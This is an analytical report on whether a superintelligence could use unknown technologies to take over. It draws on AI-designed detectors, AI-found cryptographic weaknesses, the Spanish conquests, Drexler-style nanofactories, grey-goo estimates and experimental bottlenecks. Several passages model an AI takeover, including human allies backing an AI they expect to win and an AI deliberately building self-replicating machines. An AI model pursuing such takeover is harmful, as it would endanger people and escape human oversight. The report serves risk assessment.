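A search inside a simulator can still surprise experts, but only with new combinations of effects that the simulator already contains. The best example involves gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space from colliding black holes and other violent events. LIGO, the American observatory that detects them, sends laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and compares what comes back. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*.

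Their difficulty was that ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, each with its own settings to adjust. They therefore started from one large grid of beamsplitters and mirrors that contains many layouts at once. Making a mirror almost perfectly transparent in effect removes it, so the program could choose a layout by adjusting a few hundred numbers, which computers do well. The program ran a thousand of these adjustments in parallel and repeatedly stripped out parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

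It found more than 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. Krenn and colleagues also tuned Voyager's settings for each kind of signal, so the gains came from the layouts. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could therefore detect events 4.1 times as far away, which covers about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space, and should catch roughly 69 times as many.

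Physicists could work out why the designs did well. Most of the designs they examined sent laser light into the arms from the side, whereas LIGO splits a single beam at the corner. The design for detecting supernovae used very low-mass mirrors that move under the pressure of the laser light, which amplified the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The researchers recognised this as a generalisation of a known effect called an optical spring. The design for detecting neutron-star collisions was the least intuitive of the three they describe, and they gave up half its sensitivity to get a simpler version.

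Some designs also scored well because of flaws in the scoring, much as the evolved radio had. When the researchers tested designs at too few frequencies, the program produced detectors that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies and of little use between them. The main comparisons also left out the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. Calculating it showed that designs with very short cavities were far too noisy, so the researchers raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. These results are all simulated, and a real detector could be subject to other effects that the simulator leaves out.

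Nobody foresaw these designs, but anyone with the same simulator could have checked that they worked without first understanding them. Krenn and colleagues expect their method to work in other fields that have a huge space of designs, a clear measure of success, and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. Such simulators are hard to find in much of biology.

### Weaknesses in trusted cryptography

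In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public.

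Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery independently of the companies' statement. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He would not say which ones, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

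Smaller results had come earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find two improved attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. A third line of work, from November, concerned the lattice-based standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of four papers gave a new quantum attack, which is far too slow to use, and the other three supported the security of lattice-based systems.

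These findings are good evidence that AI can overturn a judgement experts had relied on. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, but here that record was a poor guide. The findings also required no laboratory, since a mathematical weakness can be found by reasoning and computation alone.

These results are weaker evidence for methods that people could not recognise. Cryptographers have always known that somebody might find a better attack, and they can often test one when they see it. A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify, because even if a computer checks a formal proof of it, human experts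 still have to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

The findings also show that a defence built for a known threat can sometimes stop an unknown one. Engineers developed the post-quantum standards because they feared quantum computers. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so they also protect against these weaknesses, and Whitehouse said they already cover about 70% of British internet traffic. This protection was partly luck, and systems that have not switched don't have it. Still, people can sometimes prepare for threats they can't describe if they avoid relying on one assumption everywhere.

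### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

None of these searches had an opponent. People who discuss AI takeover often use the Spanish conquests as an example of a contest between two sides. Hernán Cortés marched on Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (or Aztecs), in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. The city had perhaps a quarter of a million people, and it fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa a decade later with an even smaller force. Historians have spent decades arguing against the simple account in which a few people with unfamiliar weapons defeated an empire.

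Guns probably mattered less to the conquistadors than most people assume. The blog post *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) quotes the historian Matthew Restall, who argues that cannon were few and hard to move, and that powder grew too damp to fire in the humid lowlands. He thinks the steel sword is the only weapon whose value is beyond doubt. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that Restall underrates the mounted lancer, against whom people without horses had no good defence.

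*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) argues that technology was decisive in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, counting ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. Steel armour made the Spaniards nearly impervious to arrows, and they rarely lost on open ground. But the ships mattered most, because they could keep bringing men, horses and powder. The Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed between 400 and 600 of his men, but by the following April he had about 900.

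Townsend also rejects the old story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Their ruler, Moctezuma, had the coast watched after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, and later sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. His warriors soon made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners could not aim at them. They captured a cannon, saw that they had neither the skill nor the ammunition to use it, and sank it in the lake. They quickly recognised what the weapons did, but they couldn't make steel or gunpowder in time, so the Spanish kept their advantage well after the surprise had worn off.

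The Spaniards needed local allies to turn that advantage into victory. Restall notes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that African and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Townsend agrees that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers, but she adds that technology kept those allies loyal. Cortés burned towns that opposed him or that received Mexica envoys, and each ship that landed made him look more likely to win. An AI's equivalent allies would be humans, who might help it because they expected it to win.

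Historians disagree more about disease. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* presents smallpox as the reason the Aztecs could not defend themselves. Townsend doubts that it decided the war, because it also weakened the Spaniards' allies. But an epidemic that weakens both native armies and spares most of the Europeans still shifts power towards the Europeans. Restall's view seems the most balanced. He thinks that disease, native disunity and steel explain most of the outcome, and that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing.

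The evidence from Peru is thinner. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of recent books, describes how the archaeologist R. Alan Covey plays down both technology and disease there. Covey gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, and stresses that Andean soldiers fought alongside the various Spanish factions. But few people at the time recorded the last days of Inca rule, and many of the Spaniards who wrote about the conquest had not taken part in it.

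The conquest has some serious weaknesses as a comparison with a superintelligence. The two sides were equally intelligent, and the Spaniards arrived with technology developed over centuries, such as steel and ocean-going ships, and had a supply line to the places that made it. What they built during the campaign had mixed results. A master shipbuilder made boats that Cortés called the key to the war, but a catapult his men built during the siege threw its stone almost straight up. An AI that had just thought of a new weapon might be more like the catapult crew than the shipbuilder.

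Cortés and Pizarro are also unrepresentative. Restall notes that failed Spanish expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and people who want an example of a small force winning naturally choose the successes. Depopulation was severe, but native communities survived under Spanish rule, so in this report's terms the conquest was closer to a takeover than to an extinction.

### Which kind of unknown

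The table sorts the cases by the four meanings of "unknown": physics, technology, facts about complex systems, and unexpected uses of familiar tools.

| Case | What was unknown | What let people recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone-detecting circuit | A fact about a complex system | Tests on the working circuit, which left the mechanism uncertain |
| Evolved radio | An unexpected use of familiar parts | Examination with an oscilloscope |
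| Gravitational-wave detectors | A technology | Simulation, followed by analysis |
| Cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 | A method within existing mathematics, the closest match being a technology | Expert checking |
| Spanish steel, guns and ships | A technology, unknown to one side only | Seeing them in use |
| Smallpox in the Americas | A fact about a complex system | Nothing at the time, since neither side knew how it worked |

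The table omits native alliances because nothing about them was unknown, although they did as much as anything to decide the outcome in Mexico. No case involved unknown physics.

The circuit and smallpox are the strongest examples of unrecognisable means, and nobody planned either of them. When people or programs deliberately looked for something better, as with the detectors and the cryptography, experts could check what they found. A superintelligence might deliberately find methods that experts could not check, but none of these cases is an example of that. Each search could also test ideas easily, using five seconds on a chip, a simulator run or a mathematical check. A superintelligence is therefore most likely to repeat their success where ideas are just as easy to test.

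## Molecular machines, the most studied candidate

Molecular manufacturing, the atom-scale construction that Yudkowsky described, is the technology people most often name as something a superintelligence might invent. Engineers have been calculating what it could do since the 1980s, so it isn't entirely unknown, but nobody has built it, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. It is also harder to test than a cipher or a detector layout, because someone has to build the machines to find out whether they work.

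In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cells already contain molecular machines, that evolution could reach only some of the possible designs, and that protein is a weak building material. They conclude that a good enough engineer could do far better than biology. These three premises are mostly sound, but people dispute how much follows from them.

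### The machines in cells

A protein complex called ATP synthase makes the fuel for most of a cell's work. A flow of protons turns a rotor inside it, much as a stream turns a water wheel. Another protein, kinesin, hauls cargo through nerve cells by walking along a fibre at up to 200 steps a second. Microscopic factories that copy themselves already exist in the form of algae, which combine many such parts and run on sunlight. Some are only about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. Many strains double their numbers in 10 to 20 hours, and one recent strain does so in a little over two.

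The ribosome, which builds proteins, matters most for the argument. It reads a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, three letters at a time. Each triplet stands for "stop" or for one of about twenty small molecules called amino acids. Carrier molecules bring the right amino acids, and the ribosome links them into a chain, which folds into a particular shape. A chain of 51 amino acids, the length of insulin, has 20⁵¹ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁶⁶, so one machine can make an enormous variety of products from a small set of parts. Some of those products are enzymes that make other materials, so organisms can produce wood and bone even though the ribosome makes only protein.

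### What evolution could not reach

Evolution keeps small accidental changes that happen to help, and it is slow. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3%, which is a lot, still has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. For 100,000 animals, that is 2 × 11.5/0.03, or about 770 generations. For a million animals, it is about 920. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 2,763 for the larger population, which is the answer for a 1% advantage.)

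The bigger obstacle for evolution is that every step has to be useful on its own. Suppose an improvement needs five genes at once, and a tenth of the population carries each of them. Only one animal in 100,000 would have all five, and its offspring would mostly lose the combination. This is why the nerve to a giraffe's larynx runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and runs back up, about fifteen feet in all. The nerve took a direct route in the giraffe's fish ancestors, and no single mutation could reroute it, but an engineer could change several parts at once.

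Evolution also favoured a weak material. Strong bonds run along a protein's chain, but much weaker attractions hold the chain in its folded shape. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond takes about half a billionth of a billionth of a joule. The attractions in a folded protein are at least ten times weaker, and perhaps hundreds of times weaker. That weakness helps evolution, because a small change to a loosely held molecule often leaves it working, but slightly differently, while a similar change to a rigid lattice is less likely to produce anything useful.

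Engineers already beat biology at many tasks. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed. But aircraft don't find their own food or reproduce. A commenter on *For FAI*, a LessWrong post about whether people worried about AI should discuss nanotechnology, points out that they depend on concentrated fuel and a great deal of industry. The comparison supports the claim that engineers could build stronger molecular machines than those in cells. It is much weaker evidence that they could build machines better than living things at feeding and copying themselves outdoors, abilities that evolution has been improving for more than three billion years.

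### Drexler's factories

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's LEGO analogy, ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and keeping whatever sticks together, while a ribosome joins small ready-made models in a chosen order. Drexler wanted to place the individual bricks. In his method, mechanosynthesis, a machine presses a reactive molecule against one spot on the workpiece so that it bonds only there.

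A mature version would be a factory that could fit on a desk. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it would take in simple hydrocarbons such as propane and need electricity and cooling. GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, lists Drexler's main figures. Each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and perform more than a million operations a second. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and make another factory in about the same time.

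The last figure is essential to the plan. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, an arm working at a million operations a second adds 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so building a kilogram in that time takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. Nobody could make that many one at a time, but if each arm can build another, 53 doublings from a single arm are enough. Without self-replication, mechanosynthesis could make only very small samples.

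Drexler mostly chose designs that were easy to analyse over designs that would perform best. His computer designs use sliding diamond rods because, in 1992, it was easier to calculate the behaviour of rods than of electronics that small. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle looked at a less cautious design and estimated it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Drexler's cautious approach makes a design less likely to exceed the limits of its materials. It protects less against effects the designer left out, and the evolved circuits showed how easily an effect can be overlooked, even with ten transistors.

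### An oxygen tank the size of a bacterium

In *Respirocytes* (2002), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas applied Drexler's methods to a replacement for the red blood cell, starting with a tank. A flawless diamond structure should bear a working pressure of about 100,000 atmospheres, so filling the tank to 1,000 leaves a hundredfold safety margin. A natural red cell stores oxygen at the equivalent of 0.51 atmospheres, of which only 0.13 is available to the tissues.

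Tanks alone would not be enough, because without red cells a cubic centimetre of them would run out of oxygen in two minutes, and adding them to normal blood would let carbon dioxide build up. Freitas therefore added a second tank for carbon dioxide, rotors that pick molecules out of the blood and pump them in or out, power plants that burn glucose, sensors, and a computer about as capable as an IBM machine from 1960. The finished design is a sphere one micron across, with 18 billion atoms in its structure. A litre of fluid, half of it made up of these devices, would let a resting person hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

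His best-known result is that the device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as red cells of the same volume. A rough calculation gives about 240. The sphere holds 1.51 billion oxygen molecules in about 0.52 cubic microns, or 2.9 billion per cubic micron. A red cell has 270 million haemoglobin molecules that carry four oxygen molecules each, which makes 1.08 billion in about 90 cubic microns, or 12 million per cubic micron. This calculation uses all the oxygen a red cell can hold, but the cell normally releases only about a quarter of it, so the ratio for oxygen that reaches the tissues would be closer to 1,000.

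A paper design like this shows that no known law of physics would stop the machine from doing its job if the parts worked as described. It is good reason to think haemoglobin is far from the best possible oxygen carrier. It doesn't show that anyone can make the parts, or that they would keep working in blood. Freitas wrote that machines of this kind might become possible in 10 to 30 years, and most of that time has now passed.

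Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design for an artificial cell might well fail, but reply that a thousand approaches can fail as long as one succeeds. That is a fair answer to anyone who says that nothing could outperform blood, but it doesn't help estimate how long the search would take. Freitas's cell also lacks the most important ability, which is building copies of itself.

### Freitas on machines that consume the biosphere

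In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves outdoors might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this "grey goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tested the idea with numbers. (Ecophagy means eating the environment.)

He first ignored every limit except the speed of copying. He thought the simplest such machine would have about 70 million atoms. Two arms, each placing a million atoms a second, could assemble it in 35 seconds, and he allowed 100 seconds. The population's mass after time t is M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. Growing from one machine to all the carbon in living things means multiplying the mass by about 7 × 10³², and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76.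 This growth would therefore take 76 × 100 seconds, a little over two hours.

The same formula gives absurd results for bacteria. *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so in two days one cell could in principle double 144 times, and its descendants would weigh thousands of times as much as the Earth. A commenter under *For FAI* quotes a physics professor as saying "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Bacteria stop multiplying because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. A machine that could digest anything and that nothing could eat might get further, and how far would depend on what it ran out of first.

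Some chemical elements would be scarce. Sulphur makes up as much as 8% of the machine parts in Drexler's designs but only 0.2% of the human body, so waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could probably avoid much of this delay by choosing other materials. Freitas and Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that real machines wear out, suffer damage or get diverted to other work. If a machine breaks after making one copy, the population does not grow.

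Waste heat is a harder limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules of heat. He treated the Earth as a ball that absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which puts its surface at about 281 kelvin. If the surface warms by 4 degrees, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10²³ joules, which would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months, to radiate away at that rate.

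Faster machines would make the planet hotter. Even with the surface at the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. To finish in a few hours without boiling the biomass they consume, the machines would need a process that gave off about a thousand times less heat. Drexler thought that possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could do it.

The figure of 20 months is probably too long, because it assumes more heat than machines living on biomass alone could give off. Freitas estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, and the 20-month figure assumes five times that. Using 10²³ joules instead gives about four months. However, he also treated the Earth as a nearly perfect radiator, and a more realistic value makes the process take about 40% longer.

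Freitas treated airborne machines as a separate case. They would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air, where carbon is scarce, so copying would take much longer. Growth would also stop being exponential once the machines began to shade one another. He estimated that they could block the sunlight in about two days but would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two cases, citing him for machines that run on air and sunlight, black out the sky in under three days and also consume the entire biosphere. In Freitas's paper, the airborne machines take their carbon from the air and do not consume living things, though losing the sunlight would still be disastrous.

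He concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every version early, and he recommended that satellites watch the Earth for unexplained hot spots. He also imagined defensive machines that would inspect every plant and animal cell about once a year. In a mailing-list reply of May 2000, Yudkowsky endorsed a complaint by the programmer Hal Finney that these defenders would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in the same paper were less efficient than green plants. Finney had a point, since the defence works only if somebody builds it before the attackers appear.

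Yudkowsky and Soares now say in a footnote that Freitas's numbers are neither an upper nor a lower bound. Freitas had thought he was calculating the fastest possible case, but he gave his airborne machines heavy shielding because Drexler had assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. Drexler's assumption was a cautious one for a book about what machines can do, but it could lead a paper about their dangers to understate the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, and is almost surely not three years. They give no calculation for that range, and the low end would require the highly efficient processes for which Freitas knew of no design.

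They write that machines of this kind could kill people deliberately or as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources. Neither Drexler nor Freitas expects such machines to arise by accident. This is some reassurance about careless laboratories, but it doesn't address the risk of an AI building them on purpose.

### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded). He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, and that there isn't room for that many manipulators because they are made of atoms too (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that an atom would stick to the manipulator that carried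 it (the "sticky fingers" problem).

The two men then exchanged four letters, which Chemical & Engineering News printed as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held.

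Smalley objected that known enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. Living things, he wrote, have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel, and if Drexler's machines did not use water, they would need a field of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and no swarms of roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the ingredients together, and keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If one reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another.

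In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the one you wanted. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the better argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking something Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's last point is stronger, because experiments are needed to show whether enough reliable reactions exist. The official reviews also left that question open. GiveWell reports that a committee of the US National Academies found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions such systems would achieve. The Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that these machines were possible.

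### Heat, water and stickiness

The physicist Richard Jones is a more sympathetic critic. In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article for Physics World, he thinks some form of "radical nanotechnology" could bring great benefits, but he calls the usual pictures of tiny robots highly implausible. The Kurzweil Library's summary of the article (2004) lists three obstacles. For a robot that small, water is as thick as treacle, random collisions with molecules constantly shake it, and surfaces attract each other so strongly that loose parts tend to clump.

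The shaking is the easiest to quantify. At a temperature T, a part held in place with stiffness k wanders by about √(k_BT/k), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps the part within about 0.02 nanometres, which is accurate enough to pick out one atom, since neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, the wandering grows to 0.2 nanometres, and the arm can't reliably hit its target. A short, thick arm is stiffer than a long, thin one, and MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a proposed arm of a few million atoms that is only about three times as long as it is wide.

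One reply to Jones, in the LessWrong discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, is that scanning probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat doesn't rule out such precision. But a microscope's tip sits on a large, heavy instrument that a person can see and adjust, and nobody has shown the same control with an arm the size of a virus.

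Jones doesn't claim that Drexler's machines break any law of physics. He writes that a design is optimal only for a particular environment, and that he would not exclude rigid machines working in a very good vacuum at 3 kelvin. Cooling from 300 kelvin to 3 reduces the wandering tenfold. But a machine that needed such cold and vacuum would depend on a refrigerator and a vacuum chamber, so it could not run on just the materials and energy it found outdoors. Jones would rather borrow from biology, by putting natural molecular motors into artificial structures or copying the way living things assemble themselves.

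### Reactions that have to work

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines attempts to build Drexler's machines. Its title comes from Yudkowsky's name for one version of the idea. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond, then build complex structures with it, then run many such processes in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. The first three stages were due by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. titotal found that all the papers on the group's list were theoretical or computational. The calculations seemed sound, and the group had much less money than it wanted, so its failure to keep to the schedule is weak evidence about whether the goal is possible, though it does show that good calculations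 can be far from a working device.

Other objections come from the chemistry. The carbon fragments needed to build diamond atom by atom would react with air or water, so the work has to happen in a high vacuum. A machine the size of a cell would have to keep bringing in raw material without letting in stray gas. Drexler designed a pump for this, and the energy is not a serious problem. Emptying a cubic centimetre against atmospheric pressure takes about 0.1 joules, while making a gram of product would take 100,000 by his figure. It looks much harder to keep every seal tight in a machine that also has to open up and divide.

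Another objection concerns enzymes, which pick out the right molecule from a mixture partly by changing shape as they grip it. Anything flexible enough to do that will wobble at room temperature. A critic can argue that a self-copying machine would need enzymes, then ribosomes to make the enzymes, and would end up as a cell with no use for its robot arms. Drexler's defenders reply that an arm holding one purified ingredient doesn't have to pick it out of a mixture. That is reasonable, but something has to purify the ingredient first. Ordinary chemical plants could do much of that work for a machine in a factory, while a machine in a forest would have to do it all itself.

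Most of these objections likewise count heavily against machines that survive and multiply in the open, and much less against a factory in a sealed building with clean supplies, which is what Drexler was defending by 2003. Such a factory could still give an AI an enormous advantage. But it would need a site, power and deliveries, and people might notice it, so this would not be the sudden, invisible takeover of the grey goo scenario.

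Building the first factory is also hard. *For FAI*, whose author has done some materials science, also uses LEGO, but to illustrate the difficulty. The first machine that can place single bricks has to be made without such a machine, which the post compares to building whatever you like by shaking a bin of LEGO while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with ribosomes, which would make proteins that handle other materials, and each generation of tools would then build a stiffer and more precise one. Drexler favours a similar route. GiveWell reports that Jones doubts anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones this way, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about starting with microscopes that move single atoms.

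### What people had built by 2026

In 1989, researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name on a very cold metal surface. The work was slow and limited to two dimensions, and the result had no function. Later experiments have moved or removed single atoms on other surfaces, but none has led to a machine that makes parts for another machine.

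Protein design has advanced much further. Drexler argued in 1981 that designed proteins would be the first step towards machines that place molecules precisely. Designing them was extremely hard for decades, but AI has made it much easier. Programs such as AlphaFold predict how a protein chain will fold, and newer ones propose chains that should fold into a shape the designer wants. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that this obstacle has "melted away" and that AI will set the pace of progress from here. He also says that a long series of developments is still needed, including several more generations of materials and devices.

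Other work is also closer to biology than to *Nanosystems*. Researchers fold strands of DNA into chosen three-dimensional shapes, and some are trying to make artificial ribosomes, according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A few people still pursue the original plan. Freitas heads Nanofactory Corporation, and a commenter on titotal's post knew of two or three private companies in the field. But by 2026 nobody had shown a machine that copies itself by mechanosynthesis, and most of the progress had come from soft, wet molecules, the kind Jones prefers.

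According to GiveWell, Drexler blamed the slow progress on a lack of agreement about whether the goal was possible and how to reach it, while Jones thought the science was simply difficult. If Drexler is right, a superintelligence could remove much of the delay by producing a good plan, but if Jones is right, it would still have to learn a great deal in the laboratory.

### How much depends on this technology

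Yudkowsky and Soares say their case does not depend on molecular manufacturing. They left most material on it out of their book, and the AI in their takeover story wins without any general ability to build things atom by atom. They still think a superintelligence would probably develop something at least as powerful. Drexler also plays down molecular manufacturing, writing that the physical technologies are secondary to AI itself and that advances in robotics and automated research have similar implications.

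Readers of titotal's post disagreed about whether that position is fair. One compared it to that of a ship's passenger who insists that the ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, but her listeners should trust her a little less, especially if she has repeated the boiler claim many times. Another reader replied that the real prediction was sabotage and the boilers were only an example.

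The second reader is right about the logic, since the argument that a clever enemy would find some way to win still holds if one of those ways wouldn't work. But people chose this example because they thought it was among the clearest, so serious doubts about it should lower confidence somewhat. The doubts are strongest about machines that multiply outdoors within days, and weaker about molecular factories in general, which may well be possible but might take decades to develop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need far less time, because they think the work is mostly thinking and that testing would be quick.

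## How far thinking can replace experiments and building

How soon a superintelligence could build molecular factories, or any other unknown technology, depends on how much of the work is thinking. A faster mind finishes the thinking sooner, but cells still take time to grow and concrete still takes time to set. Beyond some point, thinking faster barely shortens the project, because the AI spends most of its time waiting for physical processes like these.

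### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project would take people C years of thinking and P years of physical work, which includes running experiments, making parts and waiting for deliveries. If an AI thinks s times as fast as people, and the thinking and the physical work have to take turns, the project takes

T = C/s + P

years. As s grows, C/s shrinks towards zero and T approaches P. Computer scientists call the same reasoning Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run faster.

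In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. The riding corresponds to thinking, because it is the part that can speed up. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the two hours of travel to 0.2, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours. That is only 2.5 times as fast, and no car could get the trip below the hour spent in the shop.

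If physical work makes up a tenth of a project's original length, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. A ten-year project could finish within a month only if the physical work took less than a month, which is under 1% of the original time.

But P can shrink as well. Much of it usually consists of experiments that must run one after another because each design depends on the previous result. If there are n rounds of length d, they take about n × d, so twenty rounds of two weeks take forty weeks. Better planning can reduce n, and a quicker test reduces d. The argument about bottlenecks is mostly about how small n and d can get. An AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed, a figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, would have the equivalent of about 190 years during a week's wait to work on reducing them.

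### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* makes the most ambitious case for a small n. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that looks like binary code. The pattern stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places, and the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, so people conclude it is a kind of picture.

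After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the picture is a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. The second picture, which arrives ten years after the first, fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third picture leads to a major revision, and after that there are few surprises.

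The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and get their laboratories to make things. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens. Yudkowsky wants readers to see themselves as the aliens and a superintelligence as the humans.

He concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. On average, one bit of data can at best halve the number of equally likely hypotheses, so a picture of four million bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2 to the power of four million.

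However, Yudkowsky also notes that a bit of data carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction for an apple by roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam might measure the apple's position to one part in a thousand. A mind listing simple theories could therefore come up with general relativity after watching the video, but it couldn't use the video to show that Einstein's theory was better than Newton's. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis, though people who repeat the claim often leave out that qualification.

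The story also supports the critics more than it seems to. A planet full of geniuses studied one picture for ten years, still had two theories, and needed new data to choose between them. Even at the end, they needed the aliens' laboratories. The story also assumes a speed-up of about 60 billion times. At 10,000 times human speed, half a billion years of thought would take 50,000 years. So the story makes it plausible that a much better mind would need far fewer experiments than we do, but gives no reason to think it would need none.

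### Learning more from each test

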